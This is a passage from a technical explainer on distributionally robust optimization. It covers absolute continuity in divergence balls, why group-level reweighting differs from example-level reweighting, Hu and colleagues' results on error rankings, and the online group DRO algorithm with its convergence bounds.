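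0.85 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.425.

If we require Q ≪ P, the adversary's best option is to move the 5% from A to B, which gives a risk of 0.22. Most of the increase from 0.18 to 0.425 therefore comes from C, a group with no training data. KL and chi-squared balls of any radius exclude distributions that put mass on C, so C's loss doesn't affect their worst case.

We can calculate the unrestricted worst case here only because the example gives a loss for C. If that loss were 50 instead of 5, the worst case over the same ball would be 2.675. If the loss is unbounded over all conceivable cases, the worst case is infinite at any positive radius. Anyone using the unrestricted ball must therefore specify which unseen cases are possible and find the model's loss on them, and the training data help with neither.

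This is a good reason to add the restriction when f does not already impose it. Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal and colleagues with introducing the restricted ball and note that most work on total variation uses it. If the centre is discrete, the restriction also reduces the worst-case problem to a finite convex program with one weight per observed outcome. Hu and colleagues include Q ≪ P in the definition of their uncertainty set, so the restriction applies for any f.

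Absolute continuity is therefore a requirement for KL and chi-squared, because their balls can't contain a Q with mass outside the support of P. A total variation ball can contain such a Q, so excluding it is a modelling decision. This makes the objective computable from the training distribution but leaves the model with no protection against C.

### Every mixture of the training groups qualifies

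Group DRO does not need a divergence to ensure absolute continuity. Its uncertainty set contains the mixtures Q = q₁P₁ + … + q_mP_m, which are absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution whenever every group has a positive share of it.

To prove this, take any event A. Because P is the mixture p₁P₁ + … + p_mP_m and no term is negative,

p_g P_g(A) ≤ P(A) for every group g.

Since p_g P_g(A) ≤ P(A) for every event A, P(A) = 0 implies P_g(A) = 0 when p_g > 0, so P_g ≪ P. By the Radon-Nikodym theorem, P_g has a density ratio r_g with respect to P, and this ratio is at most 1/p_g. If r_g exceeded 1/p_g on some event A with P(A) > 0, then P_g(A) = E_P[r_g · 1_A] would exceed P(A)/p_g, which contradicts the inequality.

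A mixture of the groups also gives probability zero to A, since every term in the mixture does. Its density ratio is at most the largest value of q_g/p_g. When the groups don't overlap, the ratio on group g is exactly q_g/p_g. In Waterbirds, an adversary who puts all the mass on waterbirds on land gives each of those 56 images a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and every other image a weight of zero. An equal mixture of the four groups gives each of those 56 images a weight of about 21 and each image of a landbird on land a weight of about 0.34.

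The proof uses no group labels, so it applies even if nobody knows what the groups are. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, observes that text datasets often mix dialects, such as American and British English, without their creators realising it. The distribution of British English sentences is still absolutely continuous with respect to such a dataset's distribution, as long as British English has a positive share. However, training directly on the worst dialect does require labels.

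The same bound helps with choosing a radius when the groups are unknown. In *DORO*, a method that makes DRO less sensitive to outliers, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) assume only that every group has a share of at least α. The groups may overlap, as when one person counts as both White and male. Each group's density ratio is still at most 1/α, because conditioning on an event of probability at least α cannot multiply any probability by more than 1/α. They show that a chi-squared ball covers the worst group if its radius is (1/α − 1)², with the divergence defined without their factor of one half.

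That radius is safe but much larger than necessary, because a radius of (1 − α)/α already lets the adversary put all the mass on a group with share α. For the smallest Waterbirds group, this smaller radius is about 85, while the squared formula gives 7,161. A radius of 4,794 is already enough for the ball around the training set to contain every reweighting, including one that puts all the mass on a single image.

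The mixture set leaves out any group with a share of zero, such as the waterbirds on city rooftops. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), the groups are combinations of tests that doctors ordered. Group DRO allows for any change in how often doctors order each of these combinations, but if they start ordering one that was absent from the training distribution, the new patients belong to no group in the mixture.

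### Very small groups

A divergence ball can allow weight on a small group but still limit that group's influence. In a chi-squared ball of radius 1, a group with a training share of 0.0001 can reach a share of only about 1%. That is a hundred times its training share, but even if the model does badly only on this group, about 99% of the weight in the adversary's objective will still be on other data.

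The choice of f determines how quickly a group's influence falls as the group gets smaller. All four balls below let a group with a 10% share grow to 40%, but their limits for smaller groups differ widely. The entries are the largest shares the adversary can give a group.

| Ball | Training share 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 40% | 4% | 0.04% | 0 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | 40% | 11% | 1% | 0 |
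| KL, ρ ≈ 0.311 | 40% | 16% | 6% | 0 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.3 | 40% | 31% | 30% | 30%, or 0 if Q ≪ P is required |

With CVaR, chi-squared and KL, the largest share of the worst-case distribution that a group can receive falls towards zero as its share of the training data does, though slowly with KL. Excluding groups that are absent from the training data is therefore consistent with how these divergences treat very rare groups. With restricted total variation, a group that makes up one training example in a million can receive 30% of the mass, but a group with no examples can receive none. The worst case may therefore change sharply when a single example from a new group enters the training data.

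Under group DRO, the maximum mass a group can receive also jumps when its share of the training data rises above zero. The jump is larger than with a divergence ball, because a group with any positive share, however small, can receive all the mass. This is an advantage for a designer worried about a rare but important group, provided the group has a label and enough examples to estimate its risk.

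### The adversary has only n points

So far P has been the true training distribution. In practice the centre of the ball is the empirical distribution P̂ₙ, which has mass only on the n training examples. The condition Q ≪ P̂ₙ is much stronger than Q ≪ P. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that it forces Q to be a distribution over the training examples. The adversary can repeat some photographs and drop others, but it can't supply a new photograph, even one of a common species in ordinary light.

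If P is continuous, it is not absolutely continuous with respect to P̂ₙ, because the event that a new example differs from every training example has probability zero under P̂ₙ and probability one under P. Every KL or chi-squared ball around P̂ₙ therefore excludes P, however large n and ρ are. Digital photographs are technically discrete, since a grid of pixels can be filled in only finitely many ways, but the number of ways is so large that the chance of an exact repeat is negligible.

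The sample can also miss an entire group. A group with a share of 0.001 is absent from 1,000 independent draws with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and appears at most once with probability about 0.74. About 3,000 draws are needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The group's distribution satisfies P_g ≪ P whatever the sample contains, but if the sample has no member of the group, P_g ≪ P̂ₙ is false and no reweighting of the sample can represent P_g.

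*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) defines the empirical group DRO objective only for nonempty groups. The objective divides each group's total loss by its number of examples, so the average is undefined for an empty group. A missing group is easy to overlook because software that builds its list of groups from the labels in the data will omit it.

In principle, divergences with linear growth treat unseen cases more naturally. A group absent from 1,000 draws could still plausibly have a share of 0.3%, since about 5% of samples of that size would miss such a group. A reversed KL ball of radius 0.003 around the sample allows an unseen group almost exactly this share. The difficulty, as with group C, is that the worst case then depends on a loss that nobody has measured.

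### How guarantees for the population survive

We can learn about new data from a worst case over reweighted training examples, but the proof can't rely on the ball containing P.

The simplest way to get a guarantee would be to choose a radius large enough for the ball to contain P with 95% confidence. The worst-case risk would then be an upper bound on the true risk of every model at once. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) explain in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that for f-divergences this works only when P is discrete. If P is continuous, a ball that contains it must contain every distribution. In total variation, for example, the distance between a continuous P and P̂ₙ is 1, the largest possible value, so an unrestricted ball large enough to contain P also contains everything else.

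The alternative is to compare risks instead of distributions. For a fixed model, the losses on the training examples are n numbers whose mean usually differs from the true risk by an amount of order σ/√n. A chi-squared ball of radius c/n adds a margin of √(c/n) σ̂, which is of the same order. With a suitable c and a large enough sample, the worst-case risk therefore exceeds the true risk about 95% of the time, even though P is outside the ball. Liu and colleagues note that this margin shrinks at the rate 1/√n whatever the support of P.

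Training makes the argument harder, because it selects the model after seeing the examples. A model that memorises them can have a loss of 0 on every training example and 1 on everything else. Its risk is then 0 under every Q ≪ P̂ₙ, so its worst-case risk is 0 at any radius, but its risk under a continuous P is 1. To rule this out, proofs need to limit the complexity of the set of loss functions the model can produce, much as proofs about ERM do.

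Continuity of the loss does not guarantee that the KL worst case is a reliable upper bound for all decisions at once. Liu and colleagues construct a continuous loss for which the probability that some decision's expected loss exceeds its predicted worst case may not fall at the required exponential rate as the sample size n grows. They fix this by smoothing the KL ball with a second distance that lets mass move slightly away from the training points.

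A guarantee against a real shift has to cover every Q within a fixed distance of P. Here the difference between Q ≪ P and Q ≪ P̂ₙ becomes important. If Q ≪ P, it has a density ratio r, and we can evaluate r at the training points. The reweighted average

(1/n) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ) ℓᵢ

is then an estimate of E_P[rℓ], which equals the risk under Q. By the law of large numbers it converges to that risk as n grows. Q may give no probability to any individual training point, but the reweighted sample can still stand in for it. No such stand-in exists for a distribution with mass outside the support of P, however many examples one collects.

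This argument deals with one Q and one model, whereas training needs the estimate to be accurate for the worst Q and for every model it might select. In 2018, Hu and colleagues described it as an open problem whether the fixed-radius objective is consistent, meaning that minimising it on a sample would, in the limit, minimise the population version. Around the same time, Duchi and Namkoong proved convergence rates for the case where f grows like a power of t with exponent greater than one, under conditions on the losses.

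The estimate is also less accurate when r is large, because a large weight magnifies the noise from the few examples that receive it. For a single group, r is 1/p_g on that group and zero elsewhere, so only the group's own examples count. Suppose a finished model's error rates are measured on fresh photographs, with as many in each group as in the Waterbirds training set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives margins of error that hold for all four groups at once with at least 95% probability. The margin is 2.7 percentage points for the 3,498 landbirds on land and 21 points for the 56 waterbirds on land. The actual estimation errors will usually be smaller, but the group whose risk matters most to group DRO is often the hardest to measure accurately.

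## Why let the adversary reweight groups and not single examples?

An adversary who can reweight every example separately will put the most weight on the examples the model gets wrong. In classification, this largely defeats the purpose of the method. Hu and colleagues proved in 2018 that when risk is the share of misclassified examples, the worst case over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers in the same order as their ordinary error rates. Group DRO avoids this by giving all the examples in a group the same weight.

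### Ranking classifiers by their errors

The result concerns the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so a classifier's risk is its error rate, e. By the theorem, the risk in the worst case over the ball rises strictly with e until the worst case reaches 1, and then stays there. Of two classifiers, the one with fewer errors on average therefore has the lower worst case, unless both worst cases equal 1. This holds for any f-divergence and any positive radius, and for the training sample as well as for P.

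The proof has two steps. Suppose the adversary has found the best weights against some classifier. Replace the weights on the misclassified examples by their average, and do the same for the correctly classified ones. The reweighted risk stays the same, because all errors have the same loss, and the divergence can't rise, because f is convex. The adversary therefore needs only two numbers, a weight r₁ for errors and a weight r₀ for correct answers, and the problem becomes

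maximise e r₁ subject to (1 − e) r₀ + e r₁ = 1 and (1 − e) f(r₀) + e f(r₁) ≤ ρ, with r₀, r₁ ≥ 0.

The classifier enters this problem only through e. Which examples it gets wrong, and which group they belong to, makes no difference.

We still have to show that the maximum increases with e. Suppose the first classifier has error rate e and worst-case risk v, with v below 1, and the second has a higher error rate e′. If e′ is at least v, the second classifier's worst-case risk exceeds v, because the adversary can always raise the risk above the ordinary risk. If e′ is below v, the adversary can raise the second classifier's risk to v by giving errors weight v/e′ and correct answers weight (1 − v)/(1 − e′). Both weights are closer to 1 than those it needed against the first classifier, so they use less divergence, and the adversary can use the rest to push the risk above v.

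For chi-squared, the formula for the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation makes the dependence explicit. The variance of a 0-1 loss is e(1 − e), so the worst-case risk is

e + √(ρ e(1 − e))

for error rates up to 1/(1 + ρ), and 1 beyond that. The variance penalty adds no information here because the mean already determines the variance.

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%. One classifier makes no errors on A but gets half of B wrong, while another gets 8% of each group wrong. The radius is 1.

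| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on A | 0% | 8% |
| Error rate on B | 50% | 8% |
| Average error rate | 5% | 8% |
| Worst case over the chi-squared ball | 0.268 | 0.351 |
| Largest group risk | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Minimising the worst case over the ball selects classifier 1, as ERM would. Minimising the largest group risk selects classifier 2.

The disagreement comes from how the adversary weights examples. Against classifier 2, whose errors are spread evenly, the adversary leaves the shares of A and B unchanged but raises the error rate inside each group from 8% to 35%. Against classifier 1, it raises B's share to about 31% but also raises the error rate inside B from 50% to 87%. Neither change is a group shift, because both alter the error rates inside the groups.

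A different radius would not reverse the order, but one large enough for both worst cases to equal 1 would produce a tie. Hu and colleagues conclude that anyone who chooses the strength of regularisation by the worst-case error rate over a ball will pick the setting with the lowest ordinary error rate.

### Training with a surrogate loss

The 0-1 loss is hard to optimise, so in practice training uses a surrogate such as the logistic or cross-entropy loss, which also depends on the model's confidence. Hu and colleagues prove two theorems, under different assumptions, about whether the ball can give robust classifiers when the adversary reweights a surrogate. Both involve classification-calibrated losses. Minimising the average of such a loss over all possible functions gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the most probable label for every input and so has the lowest error rate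 attainable under P.

One theorem assumes the learner knows P exactly and may use any measurable function as its classifier. It also requires f to be differentiable and the loss to be classification-calibrated and to treat the classes symmetrically. In the binary case, this symmetry means the loss must depend only on the product of the output and the label, coded as +1 or −1. Under these assumptions, any solution of the DRO problem agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier for P on almost all inputs under the worst-case distribution. At least one solution agrees with it on almost all inputs under P. With KL and a bounded loss, every solution does, because the worst-case weights are then exponential and never zero.

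The argument is by contradiction. Suppose the DRO solution predicts "landbird" for some photograph when "waterbird" is the more probable label under P. This can be optimal for the learner only if the adversary has given extra weight to "landbird". But with that prediction, the loss is higher when the true label is "waterbird". The adversary could therefore raise the risk by moving some weight back to "waterbird", and this would not increase the divergence because it makes the two weights more equal. So the adversary's original weights were not optimal.

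The other theorem covers finite samples and restricted models, including linear classifiers and deep networks. It assumes a single real-valued output and a differentiable loss. At a stationary point of the DRO objective, where the gradient is zero, the adversary's weight on each example is a non-decreasing function h of the example's loss ℓ. This weight multiplies the gradient of that example's loss. Ordinary ERM therefore has the same stationary point if it uses a new loss whose derivative with respect to the model's output is h(ℓ) times the old derivative.

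The new loss is "steeper": it penalises large losses more heavily, as the exponential loss does compared with the logistic loss. If the original loss is convex and classification-calibrated and depends only on the product of output and label, the steeper loss has these properties too, provided h is positive where the output is zero, which is always true with KL. Training over the ball is then a form of ERM with a different calibrated loss. The target is still the best classifier for the training distribution, but training is more sensitive to outliers.

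### From a divergence ball to the largest group risk

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that nothing ties the weights of different examples together. Their remedy is to keep the ball but allow only group shifts within it, so that every example in group g gets the same weight q_g/p_g. The worst-case risk becomes

max over q of Σ_g q_g R_g(θ), subject to Σ_g p_g f(q_g/p_g) ≤ ρ,

where the q_g are non-negative and sum to one. The adversary now chooses m numbers instead of n. For Waterbirds, that means 4 instead of 4,795.

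When the adversary can reweight only groups, the average error rate no longer determines the worst-case error rate, even if the radius stays the same. At a chi-squared radius of 1, which lets B reach 40% of the data, classifier 1 has a worst-case error rate of 20%, while classifier 2 stays at 8% whatever the shares. The order of the two classifiers reverses as soon as B can exceed 16%, which takes a radius of only 0.04. The variance penalty now applies to differences between group risks, which the average does not determine.

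Hu and colleagues also prove a convergence rate for the new objective. For models linear in θ, under conditions on the loss, the regularisation and f, the worst-case risk of the trained model approaches the best achievable value at the rate n^(−1/4), so halving the gap takes 16 times as much data. They attribute the slow rate to the inner maximisation and think a proof for a particular f might improve it.

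Group DRO follows from enlarging the radius. To put all the mass on group g, the adversary must give that group a weight of 1/p_g and everything else a weight of zero, at a divergence of

p_g f(1/p_g) + (1 − p_g) f(0).

The radius required for group g is 1/p_g − 1 for chi-squared, as found earlier, and log(1/p_g) for KL. The table gives this radius for each Waterbirds group.

| Group | Chi-squared radius | KL radius |
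|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.54 | 1.51 |
| Landbirds on water | 25.1 | 3.26 |
| Waterbirds on land | 84.6 | 4.45 |

The set of allowed shares is convex, so if it contains each group on its own, it contains every mixture of them. With a chi-squared radius of 84.6 or a KL radius of 4.45, the divergence constraint no longer excludes any mixture of the four groups, so the shares only have to be non-negative and sum to one. Sagawa and colleagues use this uncertainty set.

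For a fixed model, the risk Σ_g q_g R_g(θ) is linear in q, so its maximum over all mixtures is at a corner, where one group has all the mass. The objective is therefore

min_θ max_g R_g(θ).

The objective does not contain ρ, f or the training shares p_g. In principle, doubling the number of landbirds on land would leave the objective unchanged, although it would make the estimate of that group's risk more accurate.

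A designer may not want to minimise the largest group risk, particularly with many groups. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) treat each class label as a group. They show that a ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has an average error rate of about 24%, but close to 80% on its worst classes. An adversary free to choose any mixture of classes would test the model on a single class. Zhang, Menon and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, so they restrict the adversary to a KL ball of finite radius around the training proportions. They describe the largest class risk as the case of infinite radius, but if the divergence is KL of Q from P, a finite radius is enough to reach it. For a thousand equally common classes, that radius is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

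### Large radii without groups

An example-level ball doesn't need group labels. If its radius is large enough to include the smallest group, it contains every mixture of the groups, so its worst-case risk is an upper bound on the largest group risk. But the ball also contains many other distributions. With Waterbirds, the adversary could put all the mass on any 56 training images, and of the more than 10¹³¹ ways to choose them, only one gives the group of waterbirds on land.

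For a classifier that makes at least 56 errors, some of those choices consist entirely of errors, so its worst-case error rate is 100%. The same applies under P to any classifier with an average error rate of at least 1.2%, the share of the smallest group. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM-trained network, with an average error rate of 2.7% and 40% on its worst group, would therefore have a worst-case error rate of 100%, as would a network that got 3% of every group wrong. The bound is valid for both networks but doesn't help in choosing between them. The largest group risk is 40% for the first network and 3% for the second.

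Sagawa and colleagues build the uncertainty set from groups because, they argue, a model trained over a general divergence ball may be optimising for implausible distributions. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which develops an alternative for data without group labels, explains that reducing the radius limits how much mass the adversary can move, but not which examples it can move the mass to. The examples with the highest losses may have nothing in common except being mislabelled. No plausible change in the world would make exactly those examples more common, and a model that learns to fit them learns the wrong labels.

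### Testing the group constraint

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, DRO with an example-level ball and DRO with a group-level ball on eight classification datasets. They used linear models with cross-entropy loss, and both forms of DRO used a KL ball of radius 0.5. In the main experiment, the groups were the class labels. The table gives the percentage error on held-out data, first the average and then the worst case over the group-level ball. The results are means over 50 random splits into training and test data.

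| Dataset | Average: ERM | Example-level | Group-level | Worst case: ERM | Example-level | Group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
| phishing | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20newsgroups | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
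| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

The group-level method had the lowest worst-case error rate on seven datasets, but not on satimage, where it was level with ERM (39.6% against 39.5%) and its average error was seven points higher. It raised average error on every dataset except phishing, and the improvement in the worst case did not always justify the increase. On adult, average error rose by 3.4 points while worst-case error fell by 11.3, whereas on MNIST average error rose by 2.7 points and worst-case error fell by only 0.6.

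The example-level method made more errors on average than ERM on all eight datasets, though the difference on adult was negligible. Hu and colleagues infer from their theorem on the 0-1 loss that it must also have done poorly on the worst-case error rate over its own ball. They suspect it was too sensitive to outliers.

In a further test on four of the datasets, they merged classes into broader labels and used the original classes as groups. For MNIST, for instance, the task became telling odd digits from even ones. The group-level method had the lowest worst-case error rate on all four, but its average error rate on letter was 34.2%, compared with 17.5% for ERM. Results with chi-squared were mostly similar, except that the group-level method now beat ERM on satimage with class labels as groups and narrowly lost to it on letter with merged classes.

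These results are weaker evidence than they may look, because group-level training should do well on the worst-case error rate, which uses the same groups, divergence and radius. The experiment shows that the advantage carries over from training data to held-out data and from cross-entropy to error rates. It doesn't show that real shifts follow these groups, since every test set came from the same source as its training set.

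### The case for example-level balls

Example-level balls can still be useful, because the theorem on the 0-1 loss covers only error counts, and training with a surrogate loss can lead to a different classifier. Suppose classifier 1 is confident, with a loss of 0.05 on each correct answer and 3 on each error, while classifier 2 is less confident, with losses of 0.2 and 1. Classifier 1 has the lower average loss, at 0.20 against 0.26. But at a chi-squared radius of 1, its worst-case loss is 0.84 and that of classifier 2 is 0.48, so DRO now selects classifier 2, which has the lower worst-group error.

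It does so because classifier 2 makes low-confidence predictions, not because its errors are spread evenly over the groups. If we swap the two pairs of losses, the worst-case losses become 0.41 for classifier 1 and 1.09 for classifier 2, and DRO selects classifier 1 again.

Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. On the blood dataset, which has two classes, the example-level method had a logistic loss of 0.69 both on average and in the worst case over its ball, while ERM had a loss of 0.52 on average and 1.04 in the worst case. A loss of 0.69 is log 2, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. The adversary can't raise that model's loss by reweighting, because the loss is the same on every example. The example-level method did achieve its guarantee for the surrogate loss, but by making the model almost completely unsure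 of its predictions.

The theorems on surrogate losses also allow DRO and ERM to give usefully different classifiers. The theorem that recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier assumes that the learner can use any function. A linear model usually can't represent that classifier, so fitting one involves a compromise between different parts of the data, and the choice of loss affects that compromise. The finite-sample theorem does cover linear models, but it shows only that the DRO solution is a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. That loss depends on the data, and minimising it need not give the same solution as ERM with the original loss.

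Duchi and Namkoong use experiments to argue for reweighting single examples. In their rotation experiment, linear classifiers trained with an example-level ball did better than ERM. On several other tasks, they found lower losses on difficult subpopulations but moderately worse average performance. They accept that their approach is more conservative than methods that use known subpopulations, but they are concerned with the case where there is no group information, so a group-level ball is not an option. Hu and colleagues' own results give the example-level approach limited support. With class labels as groups, it had a lower worst-case error rate than ERM on the blood and letter datasets, but a higher one on five of the other six.

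The objection also does not apply to every kind of prediction. In ordinary regression, the loss at test time is often the same squared error the model was trained on, so the user does want a lower worst-case training loss. Hu and colleagues agree that the steeper loss can make a regression model robust in this sense, but they warn that outliers then become a serious danger.

### A formal definition of group structure

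So far the groups have been whatever the user marked out. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* instead defines them from a pair of distributions, P and Q, with Q ≪ P. The group structure of the pair is the smallest finite collection of disjoint sets G₁, …, G_K such that

- Q(G₁ ∪ … ∪ G_K) = 1 and Q(G_k) > 0 for every k;
- inside each G_k, the conditional densities of P and Q are positive and equal almost everywhere.

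Such a collection may not exist, but if it does, it is unique. The shift from P to Q is a group shift if the collection exists and P and Q differ only in the probabilities of the sets G_k.

Under the definition, the density ratio r must take only finitely many values where Q has mass, and the groups are the regions where r is constant. The collection of groups must be the smallest possible, so two regions with the same ratio belong to one group. Suppose the two small Waterbirds groups each became five times as common, rising together from 5% to 25% of the photographs, while the two large groups shrank in proportion. This shift has only two groups, the photographs whose background matches the bird and those whose background doesn't. The four labelled groups still cover this shift, as they cover any shift whose groups are unions of labelled groups.

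The choice of labelled groups therefore matters a lot. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* cites a concern, which Kearns and colleagues called "gerrymandering" in 2018, that protecting a few groups fixed in advance may not protect the smaller subgroups within them. For example, a model could have low risk overall on waterbirds on land and still fail on the ducks among them.

Finer groups reduce this problem but give the adversary more freedom. At the extreme, each training example is its own group, and the largest group risk is the loss on the hardest example. The formal definition allows this, because any reweighting of n examples has at most n different weights and so always has a group structure, even if one group contains only mislabelled photographs. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* therefore adds the assumption that a simple rule, such as whether the background is water, can pick out each group among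 examples with the same label.

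## How is the worst-group objective minimised?

Finding the largest group risk exactly requires computing the loss on every training example again each time the model changes. Sagawa and colleagues avoid this with an online algorithm that updates the model and the adversary's group weights together, one example or small batch at a time. Its running time was within 5% of that of ordinary training for the same number of passes over the data. The algorithm provably approaches the optimum when the loss is convex, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are non-convex.

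### The online algorithm

The algorithm stores the parameters θ and the group weights q₁, …, q_m, which usually start out equal. Two step sizes, η_q and η_θ, control how fast the weights and the parameters change. Each step has five parts:

1. Choose one of the m groups, g, uniformly at random.
2. Draw an example (x, y) from group g and compute its loss ℓ.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ).
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again sum to one.
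5. Replace θ by θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.

Suppose there are two groups, A and B, with weights (0.5, 0.5), η_q is 1, and the algorithm draws an example from B with a loss of 0.9. It multiplies B's weight by e^0.9 ≈ 2.46, which makes it 1.23, and then divides both weights by their sum, 1.73. B now has a weight of about 0.711 and A has 0.289, so the gradient step on this example is scaled by 0.711. If the next draw comes from A and has a loss of 0.1, A's weight rises to 0.310 and B's falls to 0.690.

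Any draw with a positive loss raises the weight of its group. Over many draws, the weights depend on how fast each group's losses add up, because q_g is proportional to its starting value times exp(η_q S_g), where S_g is the sum of the losses drawn from group g so far. With a smaller step size of 0.01, the first draw above would raise B's weight only to 0.502, but after 1,000 steps split evenly between the groups, with the losses still at 0.1 and 0.9, B's weight would reach 0.98. In training, B's loss should fall as its weight grows, and the weights stop drifting once the groups' losses are equal.

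The uniform choice of group in part 1 matters. If the algorithm instead drew examples in the training proportions of the earlier two-group example, S_A would grow on average by A's share times its loss, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per step, and S_B would also grow by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The weights would not tend to move towards B, even though B's loss is nine times A's.

### Soft updates and noisy batches

An alternative is to train only on the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues describe the earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues this way, and report that it was unstable in some settings. When two groups have similar losses, a little noise can move all the weight from one to the other. Under the soft update, with a step size of 0.01 and losses of at most 1, a single draw can change a weight by at most about 0.25 percentage points.

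Noise also biases the maximum upward. Suppose two groups both have a true risk of 0.5, and an example from either has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The larger of two such losses, one from each group, averages 0.75. A weighted average of the two, with weights fixed before the draw, averages 0.5, the true risk. Carmon and Hausler say the maximum is why unbiased gradient estimates that take little compute are hard to obtain for group DRO.

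In the soft update, the new weights maximise the drawn loss, weighted by q_g, minus 1/η_q times the KL divergence from the old weights. They are therefore the same exponential weights as those of the KL adversary in the earlier sections, with the old q as the centre and a temperature of 1/η_q. A small η_q keeps the new weights close to the old ones, so many draws contribute to the current weights.

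Batches reduce the noise but can miss a group entirely, and a missing group gets no increase in weight, however high its loss. The smallest of MultiNLI's six groups makes up 0.74% of the training set. If batches follow the training proportions, a batch of 8 misses that group 94% of the time and a batch of 32 misses it 79% of the time. Choosing groups uniformly lowers these figures to 23% and 0.3%. When a batch holds only one example from a group, a mislabelled example can push the group's weight the wrong way. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on MultiNLI with a batch size of 32 instead of the software's default of 8, and found that the larger batches made optimisation less noisy, especially for ERM, and slightly improved worst-group accuracy.

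### The convergence bound

The guarantee is for θ̄, the average of the parameters over T steps. Its error is the amount by which its largest group risk exceeds the best achievable one:

ε_T = max_g R_g(θ̄) − min_θ max_g R_g(θ).

Suppose the loss is convex in θ, lies between 0 and M, and has gradients of length at most G. Suppose also that θ stays in a convex set of vectors of length at most B. Sagawa and colleagues then prove that

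E[ε_T] ≤ 2m √(10(B²G² + M² log m)/T),

where the expectation is over the random draws. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. With four groups and B = G = M = 1, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 153,000 steps. With eight groups, it takes about 788,000.

The proof treats training as a repeated game. Let L(θ, q) = Σ_g q_g R_g(θ), and let θ_t and q_t be the parameters and weights at step t. Since L is convex in θ and linear in q,

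ε_T ≤ (1/T)[max_q Σ_t L(θ_t, q) − Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t)] + (1/T)[Σ_t L(θ_t, q_t) − min_θ Σ_t L(θ, q_t)].

The first bracket is the adversary's regret, which is how much more it could have gained by playing the best fixed weights throughout, and the second is the learner's regret. If both grow more slowly than T, the error goes to zero.

For the learner, write v_t for the gradient used at step t and compare θ_t with any fixed alternative θ′. A gradient step gives

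‖θ_{t+1} − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ′‖² − 2η_θ ⟨v_t, θ_t − θ′⟩ + η_θ² ‖v_t‖².

By convexity, the inner product ⟨v_t, θ_t − θ′⟩ is on average at least L(θ_t, q_t) − L(θ′, q_t), the learner's loss relative to θ′. Summing over all steps cancels the intermediate distances, so the regret is at most ‖θ₁ − θ′‖²/(2η_θ) plus (η_θ/2) Σ_t ‖v_t‖². A step size proportional to 1/√T balances these two terms, so the regret grows at most like √T. Dividing by T gives the 1/√T in the bound.

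The same argument applies to mirror descent, with a different measure of distance. For the group weights, the measure is KL divergence, which produces the exponential update. The bound contains log m because that is the divergence from equal weights to all the weight on one group. Sagawa and colleagues take the combined result for both players from a 2009 theorem by Arkadi Nemirovski and colleagues.

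The factor m comes from drawing one group at a time. The estimate of a group's loss must be m times the observed loss when the algorithm draws that group, and zero otherwise, to be correct on average. With four groups, a group whose every example has a loss of 0.9 gets an estimate of 3.6 a quarter of the time and 0 the rest. The gradients grow by the same factor, so mG and mM replace G and M. The algorithm leaves out the multiplication by m, which only rescales its step sizes. It also uses the new weight in part 5, whereas the theorem updates both players from the old values, but this difference is small when η_q is small.

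The bound depends on the number of draws, and it applies to the true group risks if every draw is a fresh example from P_g. When the algorithm draws repeatedly from a fixed training set instead, the bound applies only to the groups' average training losses. For example, running Waterbirds for 153,000 steps would mean drawing each of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land about 680 times.

### Fewer examples for the same error

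According to this bound, reaching an error of ε takes a number of examples proportional to m² log m/ε². Later work reduced the dependence on m to roughly linear.

One way is to draw an example from every group at every step, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023). This removes the need to multiply by m. Each step uses m examples, but the number of steps falls by a factor of m². By the same theorem, the four-group calculation then takes about 9,500 steps and 38,000 examples, a quarter as many examples as before. They also prove a version that holds with high probability instead of on average.

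Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, still used one example per step but drew its group according to the group weights q instead of uniformly. If one of four groups has a weight of 0.9, uniform sampling draws it in a quarter of the steps and has to scale its gradient by 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Sampling from q draws that group in 90% of the steps, so its gradient needs no scaling.

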